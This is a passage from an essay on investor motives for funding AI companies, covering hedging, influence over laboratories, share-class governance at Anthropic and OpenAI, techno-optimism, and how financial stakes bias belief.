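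He also assumes returns of only 2% to 8% a year and admits that government bonds paying 4% to 5% might do about as well. He calls AI shares a "psychological hedge" because he thinks people are more likely to keep saving if they have a specific threat in mind. He does fear AI, but that fear mainly motivates him to save, which he could also do by buying bonds.

Axios' *Young investors see the stock market as a form of income* (2026) reports that young people who worry about their jobs in an AI future are hedging by investing in the stock market. The article refers to shares in general, not AI companies in particular, and the survey it cites gives the claim only modest support. In that survey, *300,000 Voices* (2026) by the Oliver Wyman Forum, part of a consulting firm, 55% of Generation Z name social media as the main reason they became more interested in investing. Many older investors say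 they want another source of income, which could reflect worries about AI or about everyday expenses.

The same survey suggests that people with the least protection are leaving the market. Between 2021 and 2025, the proportion of low-income people who owned shares fell from 38% to 28%, while among high-income people it rose from 66% to 71%.

An earlier wave of automation had a similar effect. Gomes, Jansson and Karabulut (2024), in *Do Robots Increase Wealth Dispersion?*, found that households whose work was more exposed to automation moved their savings away from the stock market. Their wages had become riskier, so they took fewer risks with their savings and ended up poorer as a result. Few of them can have seen shares as insurance against automation. This is the best evidence of how threatened workers behave, because it records what they did with their money rather than what they said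 in surveys. But it covers shares in general, and fear of AI might affect people differently now that they can buy shares in the companies they fear.

Most people who own AI shares may simply expect them to go up, rather than want insurance against AI. In a survey by the investment-advice company Motley Fool, reported in KRDO's *Retail AI investors stay bullish on AI stocks*, about 60% of respondents were confident in the long-term returns of AI shares. Motley Fool sells advice on buying shares, so its respondents are probably more enthusiastic than most people.

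Professional investors buy insurance against AI's failure. The Jerusalem Post's *AI investors hedge against losses amid tech stock selloff* reports that they have turned to put options, which let the holder sell shares at a fixed price even after they fall, and credit-default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. Jacobin's *Wall Street Is Getting Very Nervous About AI* (2026) also describes major investors moving their money to protect themselves from a bursting bubble. An investor could hold AI shares in case AI succeeds and put options in case it fails, but buying the options is not evidence that the investor holds the shares as insurance against AI's success.

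A direct test would compare people with similar incomes and savings to see whether those whose jobs AI threatens own more AI shares. Without such a test, the case that people own AI shares as insurance rests on a few people who describe this motive themselves and on models in which it would be reasonable.

### Insurance that helps start the fire

Buying AI shares as insurance against the upheaval AI could cause might make that upheaval more likely, because it can help pay for AI. Fire insurance doesn't normally have this problem, since taking out a policy doesn't raise the risk of a fire.

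The translator's $15,000 makes no noticeable difference, especially if she buys her shares from an earlier owner. But if millions of people do the same, they push up the share price. A company that sells new shares at 26.5 times dividends instead of 13.3 can raise the same amount by selling half as large a stake, so fear of AI would make AI cheaper to finance. If the extra money brought the upheaval closer, more people would want insurance, and the price would rise again.

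Neither Chen nor Maresca includes this loop. In Chen's model, the yearly chance of a singularity is fixed, however much people pay for AI shares. Maresca also treats forecasts of when AI will arrive as fixed, but acknowledges that investment in research probably affects the date. If the loop is strong, buying AI shares better protects each investor but increases the danger to all of them, including the danger of a collapse in which the shares would be worthless.

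Owning AI could also change what people want from politicians. Despite its error, Proposition 3 contains the plausible idea that people may oppose AI partly because they can't insure themselves against it. If so, spreading AI shares more widely would weaken the opposition. Most small investors would still have good reason to oppose AI, since the translator's $60,000 gain is tiny compared with half of what she would earn over the rest of her career. Someone with the same salary and $2 million in AI shares might welcome losing her job. Partly for this reason, insurers usually refuse to cover people for more than they stand to lose, but nothing limits how many AI shares a person can buy.

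An investor hedging against AI who worried about contributing to the danger could avoid newly issued shares and buy only from existing shareholders. Or she could follow Gârleanu and Panageas and buy land or commodities, which AI companies need but which require no new invention. Even then, some of her money might go to a landowner who sells land for a data center.

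## Investing to gain control or influence

An investor who buys AI shares as insurance still wants money, even if only in case of trouble. Other people fund AI to influence how it develops or who is in charge afterwards. Premise 1 doesn't describe them, and they could lose all the money they invested and still get the influence they wanted.

Some investors hope to steer AI toward safety. Companies and governments more often want access to the technology, or an advantage over rivals who might get it first. A few people may want power that would outlast the disruption.

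Investors with these aims may also want a profit, so what they give up profit for is better evidence of their aims than what they say. An investor who wants to make AI safer can be expected to support rules that would lower the value of their own shares. A company that wants access would bargain hardest over licenses, chips and computing. An investor who wants lasting power would insist on voting rights that nobody can dilute, and refuse to sell them even at a very good price.

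### Steering AI toward safety

Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested early in DeepMind, a London laboratory that set out to build AGI. Musk told CNBC in June 2014 that he wanted to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence", which he thought could be dangerous, and that he had not invested for the return. Tallinn, who had a seat on DeepMind's board, has described his AI investments as a way to argue for safety from the inside.

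Musk's stake let him watch DeepMind but gave him little influence over it. When Google moved to buy the company, he tried and failed to put together a rival offer, according to Walter Isaacson's biography. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 and promised an ethics board, but never publicly named its members.

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. Two years later he told the news site Semafor that it was great to have a laboratory focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation". A month earlier he had signed an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause would have applied to Anthropic too, so it could have hurt his own investment. Signing isn't conclusive evidence of Tallinn's motive, because Musk signed the same letter in the month he incorporated his own AI company.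 Whatever Tallinn's motive was, he also stands to profit. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* names him among the early backers for whom the IPO could be a boon.

To put Tallinn's worry about proliferation in numbers, suppose an investor's money speeds up a laboratory and so raises the risk that it causes a catastrophe by 10%. The investor must then use their influence to cut that risk by about 9% just to return it to its original level (1.1 × 0.91 ≈ 1). If someone else would have provided the money anyway, any reduction is a gain. People who invest to steer AI are therefore relying on the same claim as people who say that refusing to invest would change nothing.

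One person invited to invest in an early Anthropic round, at a valuation of $1 billion, declined. They did not want to add to the risk of extinction, or to signal that the world needed another AI laboratory or that Anthropic's leaders would be careful enough. The company had invited several people known for worrying about AI, apparently hoping that their money would count as an endorsement. As this person remembers it, investing would have given them no influence anyway, because the money was to go through a separate investment vehicle whose manager held the votes.

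By May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at 965 times that figure. Later share sales would have diluted an early stake, but even a quarter of the increase would have turned $10,000 into about $2.4 million. Nobody could have known this at the time, and the first public mention of the decision dates from 2023, so it is hard to say how large the sacrifice felt. The decision is still a rare example of someone acting on premises 2 and 4 by not investing.

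Others thought the refusal was pointless, since the stake was tiny and its owner could have invested and still criticized Anthropic publicly. But early money is harder to replace than later money, and the approval of people worried about AI probably helped Anthropic hire its first researchers. A company can also keep critics out of its later funding rounds. And the investment may change the investor more than the company, because someone with a fortune in Anthropic shares has a strong reason not to campaign for laws that would lower their value.

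### Access and strategic advantage

In June 2019, a month before Microsoft announced its first investment in OpenAI, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Bill Gates and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in AI. Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief to explain why he wanted the deal. These emails are better evidence of Microsoft's motives than a press release, because they became public only through the US government's antitrust case against Google.

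Microsoft bargained for rights to OpenAI's technology rather than voting power. Its exclusive rights would end when OpenAI achieved AGI, and OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare AGI too early to change or end those rights. The Information reported in 2024 that the two companies also defined AGI financially, as AI that could earn about $100 billion in profits.

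Microsoft and OpenAI changed these terms twice. Under the October 2025 agreement described by OpenAI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft's rights would last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a simpler agreement. Microsoft kept its license until 2032 but gave up exclusivity, and it no longer had to share revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue until 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded from that phrase that the AGI clause had been removed.

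The license to models developed after AGI is directly relevant to premise 3. If a company already had a copy of a very capable model and its own data centers to run it on, it might still be able to use that model after a reordering that made its shares worthless.

Microsoft's willingness to give up exclusivity nevertheless suggests that it cared more about dependable income than about keeping OpenAI's technology from its rivals, though it may have had little choice, since OpenAI had already agreed to work with Amazon. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026) reports that Microsoft had paid in $11.9 billion of its promised $13 billion by June 2026, and that its agreements with OpenAI brought in $24.1 billion of revenue in the twelve months to that date. They brought in another $10 billion in the next quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue from customers, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*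 (Bishop, 2026). Much of this is not profit, because running OpenAI's models costs Microsoft a great deal, but Microsoft can find the arrangement attractive without having a plan for the world after AGI.

Amazon has a similar arrangement with Anthropic. In April 2026 it promised Anthropic $5 billion and up to $20 billion more later, while Anthropic promised to spend at least $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Access and profit are hard to separate for companies like these because they make the profit through access.

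The motives of Gulf states are harder to establish. Abu Dhabi set up the investment company MGX in 2024 under Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and it has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI. In May 2025 the UAE agreed to finance American data centers at least as powerful as the ones it was building at home, as part of a deal that would give it a much larger supply of advanced American chips. A fund interested only in returns would not need chips in exchange for its investment. But oil exporters also have good financial reasons to invest in a different industry, and a fund that invests in three competing laboratories is unlikely to control any of them.

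Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought investors could gain influence without asking for it. In a memo to employees that Wired published in July 2025, he explained why Anthropic would seek Gulf money after all. He warned that investors who might contribute to later rounds would have some "soft power", because the company would find it harder to refuse their requests. He proposed taking as much money as possible without agreeing to anything else. Whether a company can do that probably depends on how many other investors want to fund it.

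### A lasting position of power

People who fear what a rival would do with AGI may conclude that they should control it themselves. In 2017 OpenAI's founders discussed creating a for-profit company. Musk, then a donor to OpenAI, wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly. His co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever replied that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". All three feared that DeepMind's founder might use AGI to become a dictator, and Brockman and Sutskever saw no sense in making that possible for Musk instead. Musk left the board a few months later.

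OpenAI published these emails during Musk's lawsuit against it, and presumably chose the ones that helped its case. They still show people arguing over who would control AGI when OpenAI had no product to sell. A donor can't expect a return, so the argument can't have been about protecting one.

Sam Altman said in 2020 that OpenAI might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything that anyone on Earth could ever reach. According to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit organizations and former OpenAI employees, he added that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

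An investor who wanted lasting power could fund advanced AI even while expecting money to lose its value, because the people who control the most capable AI might write the rules of the new order. The investor would gain no such power if AI killed everyone or escaped human control. This motive also makes sense only if the investment brings some control over the company.

### What a share controls

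Shareholders normally exercise their power through the board, but at the two leading laboratories most of them have very little say over it.

Anthropic has five classes of stock. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and the cover pages of the prospectus describe them.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
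| A | The public and the founders | Up to 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

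The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, chooses four of the company's seven directors. The founders choose the other three through their Class F share. If a majority of the founders can't agree, that share is voted in line with the public's votes, so ordinary shareholders have influence mainly when the founders are divided. Anthropic told buyers that they would generally not affect any outcome "regardless of how they vote".

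Investors used to have slightly more power. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that holders of preferred shares elected one of the seven directors before the IPO. An earlier version of the charter also gave that director a special role in approving certain decisions listed in a secret agreement.

An investor who spent $1 billion in the IPO received about 12 million shares, or less than 0.1% of the company. Amazon and Google have invested far more and have no ordinary votes. If Amazon sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, they become Class A shares, which give the buyer ordinary votes.

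Investors don't seem to mind having little or no voting power. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in America in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, such companies have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while technology companies with a single class have fallen slightly behind. Alphabet's listed voting and non-voting shares have usually traded within about 1% of each other in recent years, which suggests that buyers of both are paying for profits rather than votes.

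The founders' own arrangement suggests much more of a desire for control. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $23 billion at the close of the first day of trading, and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They could give away 98% and still keep their say over the Class F share's votes.

The voting arrangement doesn't show why the founders want the votes. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* quotes the filing's explanation that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", but someone who wanted lasting power could write the same thing. The terms do make a dynasty unlikely, because the Class F share disappears once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, Mowshowitz notes, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, whose own share has no such limit. He describes the trust as a body for good corporate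 governance rather than for AI safety.

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation came out of the 2025 restructuring with slightly fewer shares than Microsoft, but unlike Microsoft, it can appoint and remove every director of the company. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) also describes an agreement with California's attorney general that lets the foundation's safety committee stop the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Normally, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough.

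Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that these protections were stronger than those in earlier proposals. But she said many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which may help. The committee's power will remain largely theoretical until it stops a release that the company wants.

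### Influence without votes

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had complete legal control of the company. On November 17 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat, and it learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. Nadella offered jobs at Microsoft to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. In an interview, Nadella pointed out that Microsoft already had the rights it needed to continue the work without OpenAI, and he described Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them". Altman was back as chief executive within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

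Investors were only part of the reason Altman returned. The employees had their own reasons to want him back, including a planned sale of their shares that would have made many of them rich. The episode also doesn't show investors overturning a safety decision, because a later independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about safety. But the employees' threat to leave was believable largely because Microsoft had promised to hire them, which it could do because it had the computers and the license. Britain's competition regulator reached a similar view in March 2025, finding that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI without controlling it.

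Few other investors could have done this, since even a pension fund with a billion dollars of OpenAI shares has no data centers to offer 700 researchers. Microsoft's influence has probably fallen as OpenAI has found other suppliers. In 2023 Microsoft used its leverage to restore a successful chief executive, which any investor interested in profit would have wanted. Showing that funders can steer a laboratory toward safety would require a different case, in which an investor used the same leverage to delay a profitable model.

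### Shares as a way to govern AGI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks shareholding could do more for the public than it does now. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that private companies should develop AGI and that people and governments anywhere should be able to buy shares in them. The country where a company is based would promise to respect those shares. Bostrom argues that this model might include more of the world than a secret national program like the Manhattan Project. He also argues that it would be far easier to set up than an international laboratory like CERN, the European particle physics center, because companies, stock exchanges and shareholder law already exist.

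The proposal relies partly on voting rights and partly on financial incentives. If a company becomes worth $50 trillion after AGI, a country that owns 2% of it would have a $1 trillion stake and much less reason to sabotage it or start a reckless rival program. The financial incentive could work even with shares that carry as little control as Anthropic's Class A, although their owners would have little say in governing AGI.

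Open investment depends on a promise that many countries might not believe. The United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, and a government that expected a conflict with America would be unlikely to entrust its future to shares held there. Open investment could also speed up AI development by giving laboratories more money, though the effect would be smaller if governments bought only existing shares.

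The person who turned down Anthropic's early offer objected that the proposal was unfair. It would protect an enormous fortune, and perhaps extra influence over the whole future, for founders and early investors who in this person's view had made the world more dangerous. Someone who stayed out for moral reasons would get nothing. Opening the market later wouldn't fix this, because newcomers would have to buy from the early owners at the new price. The richest tenth of adults also own about three quarters of the world's wealth, according to the *World Inequality Report*, so shares on open sale would probably end up distributed in much the same way.

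Defenders of the proposal answer that those investors followed the rules of the time, and that societies should be reluctant to confiscate property retroactively. They would allow some redistribution, such as an extra ten percentage points of tax on incomes or gains above $1 trillion, but not rates close to 100%. This is a reasonable argument about confiscation, but it doesn't settle whether these investors should also keep getting votes. Votes can be separated from the money, as they are in Anthropic's share classes.

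### A bid for power

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, sees talk of superintelligence as itself a bid for power. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan (2025) argues that company leaders who warn of catastrophe present themselves as humanity's "reluctant guardians". That role, he writes, requires huge investment, little regulation and decisions made by a few people. He adds that workers under algorithmic surveillance and other people whom AI already harms get less attention.

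O'Sullivan is right that the warnings benefit those who make them, but his own examples fit less well with the claim that the warnings were meant to keep governments away. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI placed its strictest duties on the developers of the largest models, and Britain created a government body to test such models. If the warnings were meant to prevent regulation, they partly had the opposite effect, at least until President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

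The essay is also mainly about the people who run AI companies, and most investors have little prospect of joining them. One obstacle is rivalry among investors. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral and is developing its own models, while Amazon backs OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon seem not to want to depend on anyone, and each investment makes it harder for another investor to dominate.

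The law also limits how much control investors can gain. *Not for Private Gain* asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's plan to take control away from its nonprofit. OpenAI dropped that part of its restructuring plan in May 2025 after talking to both offices, although investors would probably have preferred a simpler corporate structure. Antitrust authorities also examine investments that bring influence over a competitor, which gives Amazon and Google a reason to accept non-voting shares.

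The founders' control is the most effective obstacle to investors taking over Anthropic, because it leaves more than half of the general votes with seven people. But it does little to address O'Sullivan's worry that a small group will decide how everyone else lives with AI, since the founders are also a small group, even if they didn't gain control by investing.

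## Techno-optimism and other non-financial motives

Unlike investors who want control, techno-optimists may not mind who builds powerful AI as long as it arrives, because new medicines and cheap goods are worth having whoever makes them. Premise 1 is false for anyone who funds AI for that reason. They could lose their money and still achieve their purpose.

People use "optimist" in two senses. Some optimists forecast that AI will make the world better and expect to earn a good return. They are ordinary investors who doubt premise 2 or 3 rather than premise 1. Other optimists want the better world enough to pay for it. Suppose an AI fund will probably return only $80 of every $100 invested, because users will get nearly all the benefit. The first kind of optimist will decline, but the second may invest anyway and accept the $20 loss in order to help.

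Some venture investors accept lower returns for non-financial reasons. Brad Barber, Adair Morse and Ayako Yasuda estimated in *Impact Investing* (2021) that investors accepted expected returns 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points a year lower from funds that promise social or environmental benefits as well as profit. An investor who accepts 12% a year instead of 15% expects $100 to grow to $311 over ten years rather than $405, which is a substantial sacrifice but still a large profit.

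### Andreessen, Altman and Son

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote the best-known statements of techno-optimism. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he called developing AI "a moral obligation" and predicted that every child would have an endlessly patient tutor. He dismissed the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity as a "category error", arguing that software is not alive and has no goals. He worried most that China would get ahead in AI.

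In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) cited William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create, and concluded that innovation is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". The ratio describes who benefits from innovation, but it doesn't explain why people invest. A company's customers can gain far more than the company earns without its shareholders giving anything away.

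Andreessen doesn't claim that investors have non-financial motives. He cites the economist David Friedman's view that people do things for others only out of love, for money or under force, and adds that "Love doesn't scale". By this reasoning, anyone who wants a lot of AI should rely on investors who want a profit. But he considers the satisfaction of building something new more lasting than wealth.

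His forecast also largely contradicts premise 2. He expects markets to continue forever and people's endless wants to create new jobs whenever machines take over old ones, so he predicts job displacement at most. He was less certain on a July 2023 podcast, where he discussed both a paradise without labor and authoritarian rule as possible results of AI, according to Fortune (2023).

His firm has since backed the forecast with a new $1.1bn fund for chips, data centers and robots (Stanciuc, *a16z has raised $1.1bn to invest in the physical layer of AI*, 2026). The firm called the development of AI an important social mission, according to 中财网's *a16z推出11亿机器时代基金加速AI硬件建设* (2026). Venture funds normally promise their clients a profit too, so the fund is consistent with either kind of optimism.

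In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman (2021) predicted that power would shift from labor to capital and that most people would end up worse off unless policy changed. He proposed that each year large companies give a national fund new shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and that landowners pay the fund 2.5% of their land's value in cash. He estimated that within a decade every American adult could receive about $13,500 a year.

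This reordering would be mild for an AI investor. A stake that shrank by 2.5% a year would still be 78% of its original size after ten years, and Altman expected the company to become far more valuable. He promised "a floor for everyone in exchange for a ceiling for no one", although OpenAI had capped its own investors' returns two years earlier. He therefore accepted something like premise 2 but rejected premise 3. He also called the AI revolution "unstoppable", which contradicts premise 4. Altman discussed the proposal with a tax expert the following year, in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*. The United States has not adopted it.

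Masayoshi Son, who runs SoftBank, sounds the most like a believer. In June 2024 he told shareholders he was born to bring about superintelligence, which he expected by about 2035. Two years later he told them calling AI a bubble was "blasphemy against AI", according to AsiaOne's *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son* (2026). Japan Herald's *SoftBank's CEO outlines 4 pillars to drive AI expansion* adds that Son, who is 68, wants to stay on for another 10 to 15 years to pursue these ambitions.

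东方财富网's *孙正义股东大会豪言* (2026) reports that at the same meeting Son also set a target for SoftBank's net assets to grow 14-fold in 16 years, to 1,000 trillion yen, which requires growth of about 18% a year. The target assumes that in 2042, years after superintelligence arrives, the yen will still have value and SoftBank's shareholders will still own the company. It doesn't prove that Son cares mainly about money, since the head of a listed company has to talk about returns, but he is not asking his shareholders to give up any of theirs.

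### What a billionaire can't buy yet

A very rich person could have selfish reasons to fund AI even at a loss. Someone with $10 billion has little use for another $10 billion, but still can't buy a cure for Alzheimer's disease or thirty more healthy years. If AI produced such things in time, the investor might gain more from it as a patient than as a shareholder, and would benefit even if AI companies kept almost none of the value. The investor might lose some status in a world where everyone was rich, but could also win admiration for having helped create it.

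However, they would get the medicine even if other people paid for the AI. Suppose this person would pay $1 billion for the extra years, and that $1 trillion of spending on AI raises the chance of getting them by 50 percentage points. If every dollar contributes equally, giving $100 million raises the chance by 0.005 points, which is worth $50,000 to the donor. One donor's contribution, like one small investor's refusal, changes little, so the sensible selfish choice is to let others pay. The $50,000 might tip the choice between two investments that looked equally profitable, but it can't justify a large loss.

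Early donors have a better case. Suppose a new laboratory needs only $100 million and would raise the chance of gaining the extra years by one percentage point. A donor who provides $10 million of it raises the chance by 0.1 percentage points. That increase is worth $1 million to someone who values the extra years at $1 billion, which is less than the donation. A donor who would trade a $10 billion fortune for those years breaks even, because the increase is worth $10 million to them.

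Some rewards go only to people who contribute, so they avoid the free-rider problem. The economist James Andreoni used the term "warm glow" for the satisfaction people get from giving, which can explain gifts too small to make much difference to the charity. Funding AI can also bring prestige and the company of brilliant researchers. Most of these rewards come long before AGI. But prestige usually goes to people who backed the laboratory that succeeded, so someone who wants it will choose investments much as a profit-seeker would.

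A few influential people seem willing to accept a future without humans. Larry Page, one of the two founders who control Alphabet, reportedly called efforts to protect human consciousness from AI "speciesist". The story comes partly from Elon Musk, who was arguing against Page. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2023 that "we should not resist succession" by AI. Someone who held this view might not regard human extinction as a failure, but few investors have said anything like it in public.

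### How much people would give OpenAI

OpenAI started by asking for donations. *Not for Private Gain* quotes Altman as saying in 2017 that it was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". Its founders had announced pledges of $1 billion, but donors eventually gave only about $130 million.

According to a timeline published by OpenAI, its founders had realized by early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing. Ilya Sutskever wrote that July that they might be able to build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI has since said that donations alone could not keep up with the cost of computers and researchers. In October 2019, Altman said OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably". Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, compared this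 need with the $4.6 billion a year raised by the charity United Way. At that rate, United Way would need more than 26 years to raise as much as OpenAI did in its spring 2026 funding round.

The founders' account is plausible, but they also benefited from the change. *The Evolution of OpenAI* (Miller, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman's stake in OpenAI is now worth about $30 billion.

The shortage of donations suggests that few people would pay billions of dollars for AGI and expect nothing back. Those who didn't donate may still have wanted AGI, since each could hope that someone else would pay for it. And once OpenAI offered returns of up to 100 times the investment, even a sincere supporter had little reason to donate, because investing would help just as much.

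The terms became more generous to investors as the sums grew. By 2023 OpenAI had reportedly agreed to raise the cap on their returns by 20% a year from 2025, which would have brought it to about 250 times the investment by 2030. In December 2024 it said that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" (Fortune, 2024). Investors in two large rounds could reportedly reclaim up to $26.6 billion if OpenAI did not change its structure by certain deadlines.

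When OpenAI kept its nonprofit in control after all, TechTarget predicted in *Staying nonprofit could slow not stop OpenAI fundraising* that the decision was unlikely to slow fundraising much, and investors did keep funding the company. They accepted the nonprofit's control but no longer accepted a limit on their profits, which is the choice that people who invest for the money would make.

Large funders mostly invest other people's money, so they need at least the prospect of a profit. A fund manager may personally hope that AI will bring abundance, but has no right to spend clients' savings on that hope alone.

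The motives of OpenAI's early funders are harder to judge. OpenAI called its first investors "mission-aligned, impact-focused". Someone who cared about the mission could invest "in the spirit of a donation", but someone who saw a 5% chance of a hundredfold return could accept the same terms. The people who donated before 2019 are the clearest examples of optimism as a motive because they had no shares, though at least one of them, Musk, also wanted control.

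### Believing what pays

People who stand to profit from AI may persuade themselves that it will be good for everyone. Experiments suggest that having a stake in something can change what people honestly believe about it.

Linda Babcock and colleagues tested whether having a stake in a dispute changes how people read the evidence in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Pairs of students read the same documents about a lawsuit over a road accident and then negotiated a settlement, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. When they learned their roles before reading, 28% of the pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. The difference came from reading the documents with something to gain.

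A financial stake in an outcome can also affect how people forecast it. In an experiment by the economist Guy Mayraz, people looked at charts of past wheat prices and earned money for predicting the next price accurately. Some also received a payment that rose with the price, while others received one that fell with it. The first group predicted higher prices than the second, even though a biased forecast could cost them money. The effect isn't universal. In 2021, Kai Barron found that people with a financial stake in an outcome weighed good and bad news about equally.

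The closest parallel to AI investors comes from the American housing boom. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), by Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong, examines how managers who dealt in mortgage securities handled their own homes. If they had privately expected a crash, they should have sold their homes or put off buying. On average they did neither, and some groups were especially eager to buy. They seem to have believed in the securities they sold, though optimists may also have been more likely to take such jobs.

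Andreessen's timing fits this explanation, because his firm invested in OpenAI before he published either essay. Altman's record is more mixed. Months before he co-founded OpenAI in 2015, he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". In 2021, when he was running one of those companies, he wrote that the future could be "almost unimaginably great". But in 2023 he signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei has also given high odds of disaster, despite his fortune.

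Andreessen, Altman and Amodei disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, yet each has concluded that the companies he backs or runs should keep building it. A stake in AI may do more to convince people that their own laboratory should continue than to calm them about the risk of extinction.

Andreessen makes the same accusation against his opponents, writing that AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers". A salary can bias a researcher, but a venture capitalist has far more money at stake. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, followed one of the links Andreessen offered as evidence of people paid to attack AI. It led to a Stanford University report that found many benefits in AI as well as some causes for concern.

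### Who bears the losses

Critics complain that optimists add up the benefits for humanity and overlook the people who lose. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), written for the advocacy group the Midas Project, surveys 18 of the firm's most notorious investments, including gambling platforms and AI companion apps linked to suicide. "The firms profited, and the public paid the costs," Johnston wrote. These cases show that a company can attract investment without being good for its customers, but not that most of the firm's investments do harm, since Johnston picked the worst from a large portfolio. 404 Media argues that Marc Andreessen is fighting a strawman, since hardly anyone objects to technology in general.

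Andreessen's argument about jobs relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some work to others. This implies that people will still have something to sell, but they may not get a good price for it. If AI can translate a book for $5, no publisher will pay a person $5,000 for an equally good translation. Altman's view that most people will lose out without new policies is closer to the critics' position. An investor who shares his forecast but opposes the taxes is accepting those losses on other people's behalf.

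Optimists reply that people would also die because of a delay. Andreessen calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been delayed, "a form of murder". About 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of the world's population. If AI ended all death the moment it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a one-year delay would lead to the deaths of 0.76% of the people now alive. The delay would still save more of them than it killed if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. If that chance is 10%, the low end of Amodei's range, the delay would have to reduce it by only about a thirteenth.

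Andreessen thinks AI poses almost no danger that a delay could remove, so he sees any delay as a pure loss. He and the people who want to slow AI down could value every life equally and still disagree, because they mainly dispute how dangerous AI is and whether more time would make it safer.

Personal stakes also depend on age. A 75-year-old American can expect to live about 12 more years and might gain decades from better medicine, whereas a small child would risk more than 70 years. An older investor could reasonably accept a gamble that would be bad for the child, who has no say in the investment.
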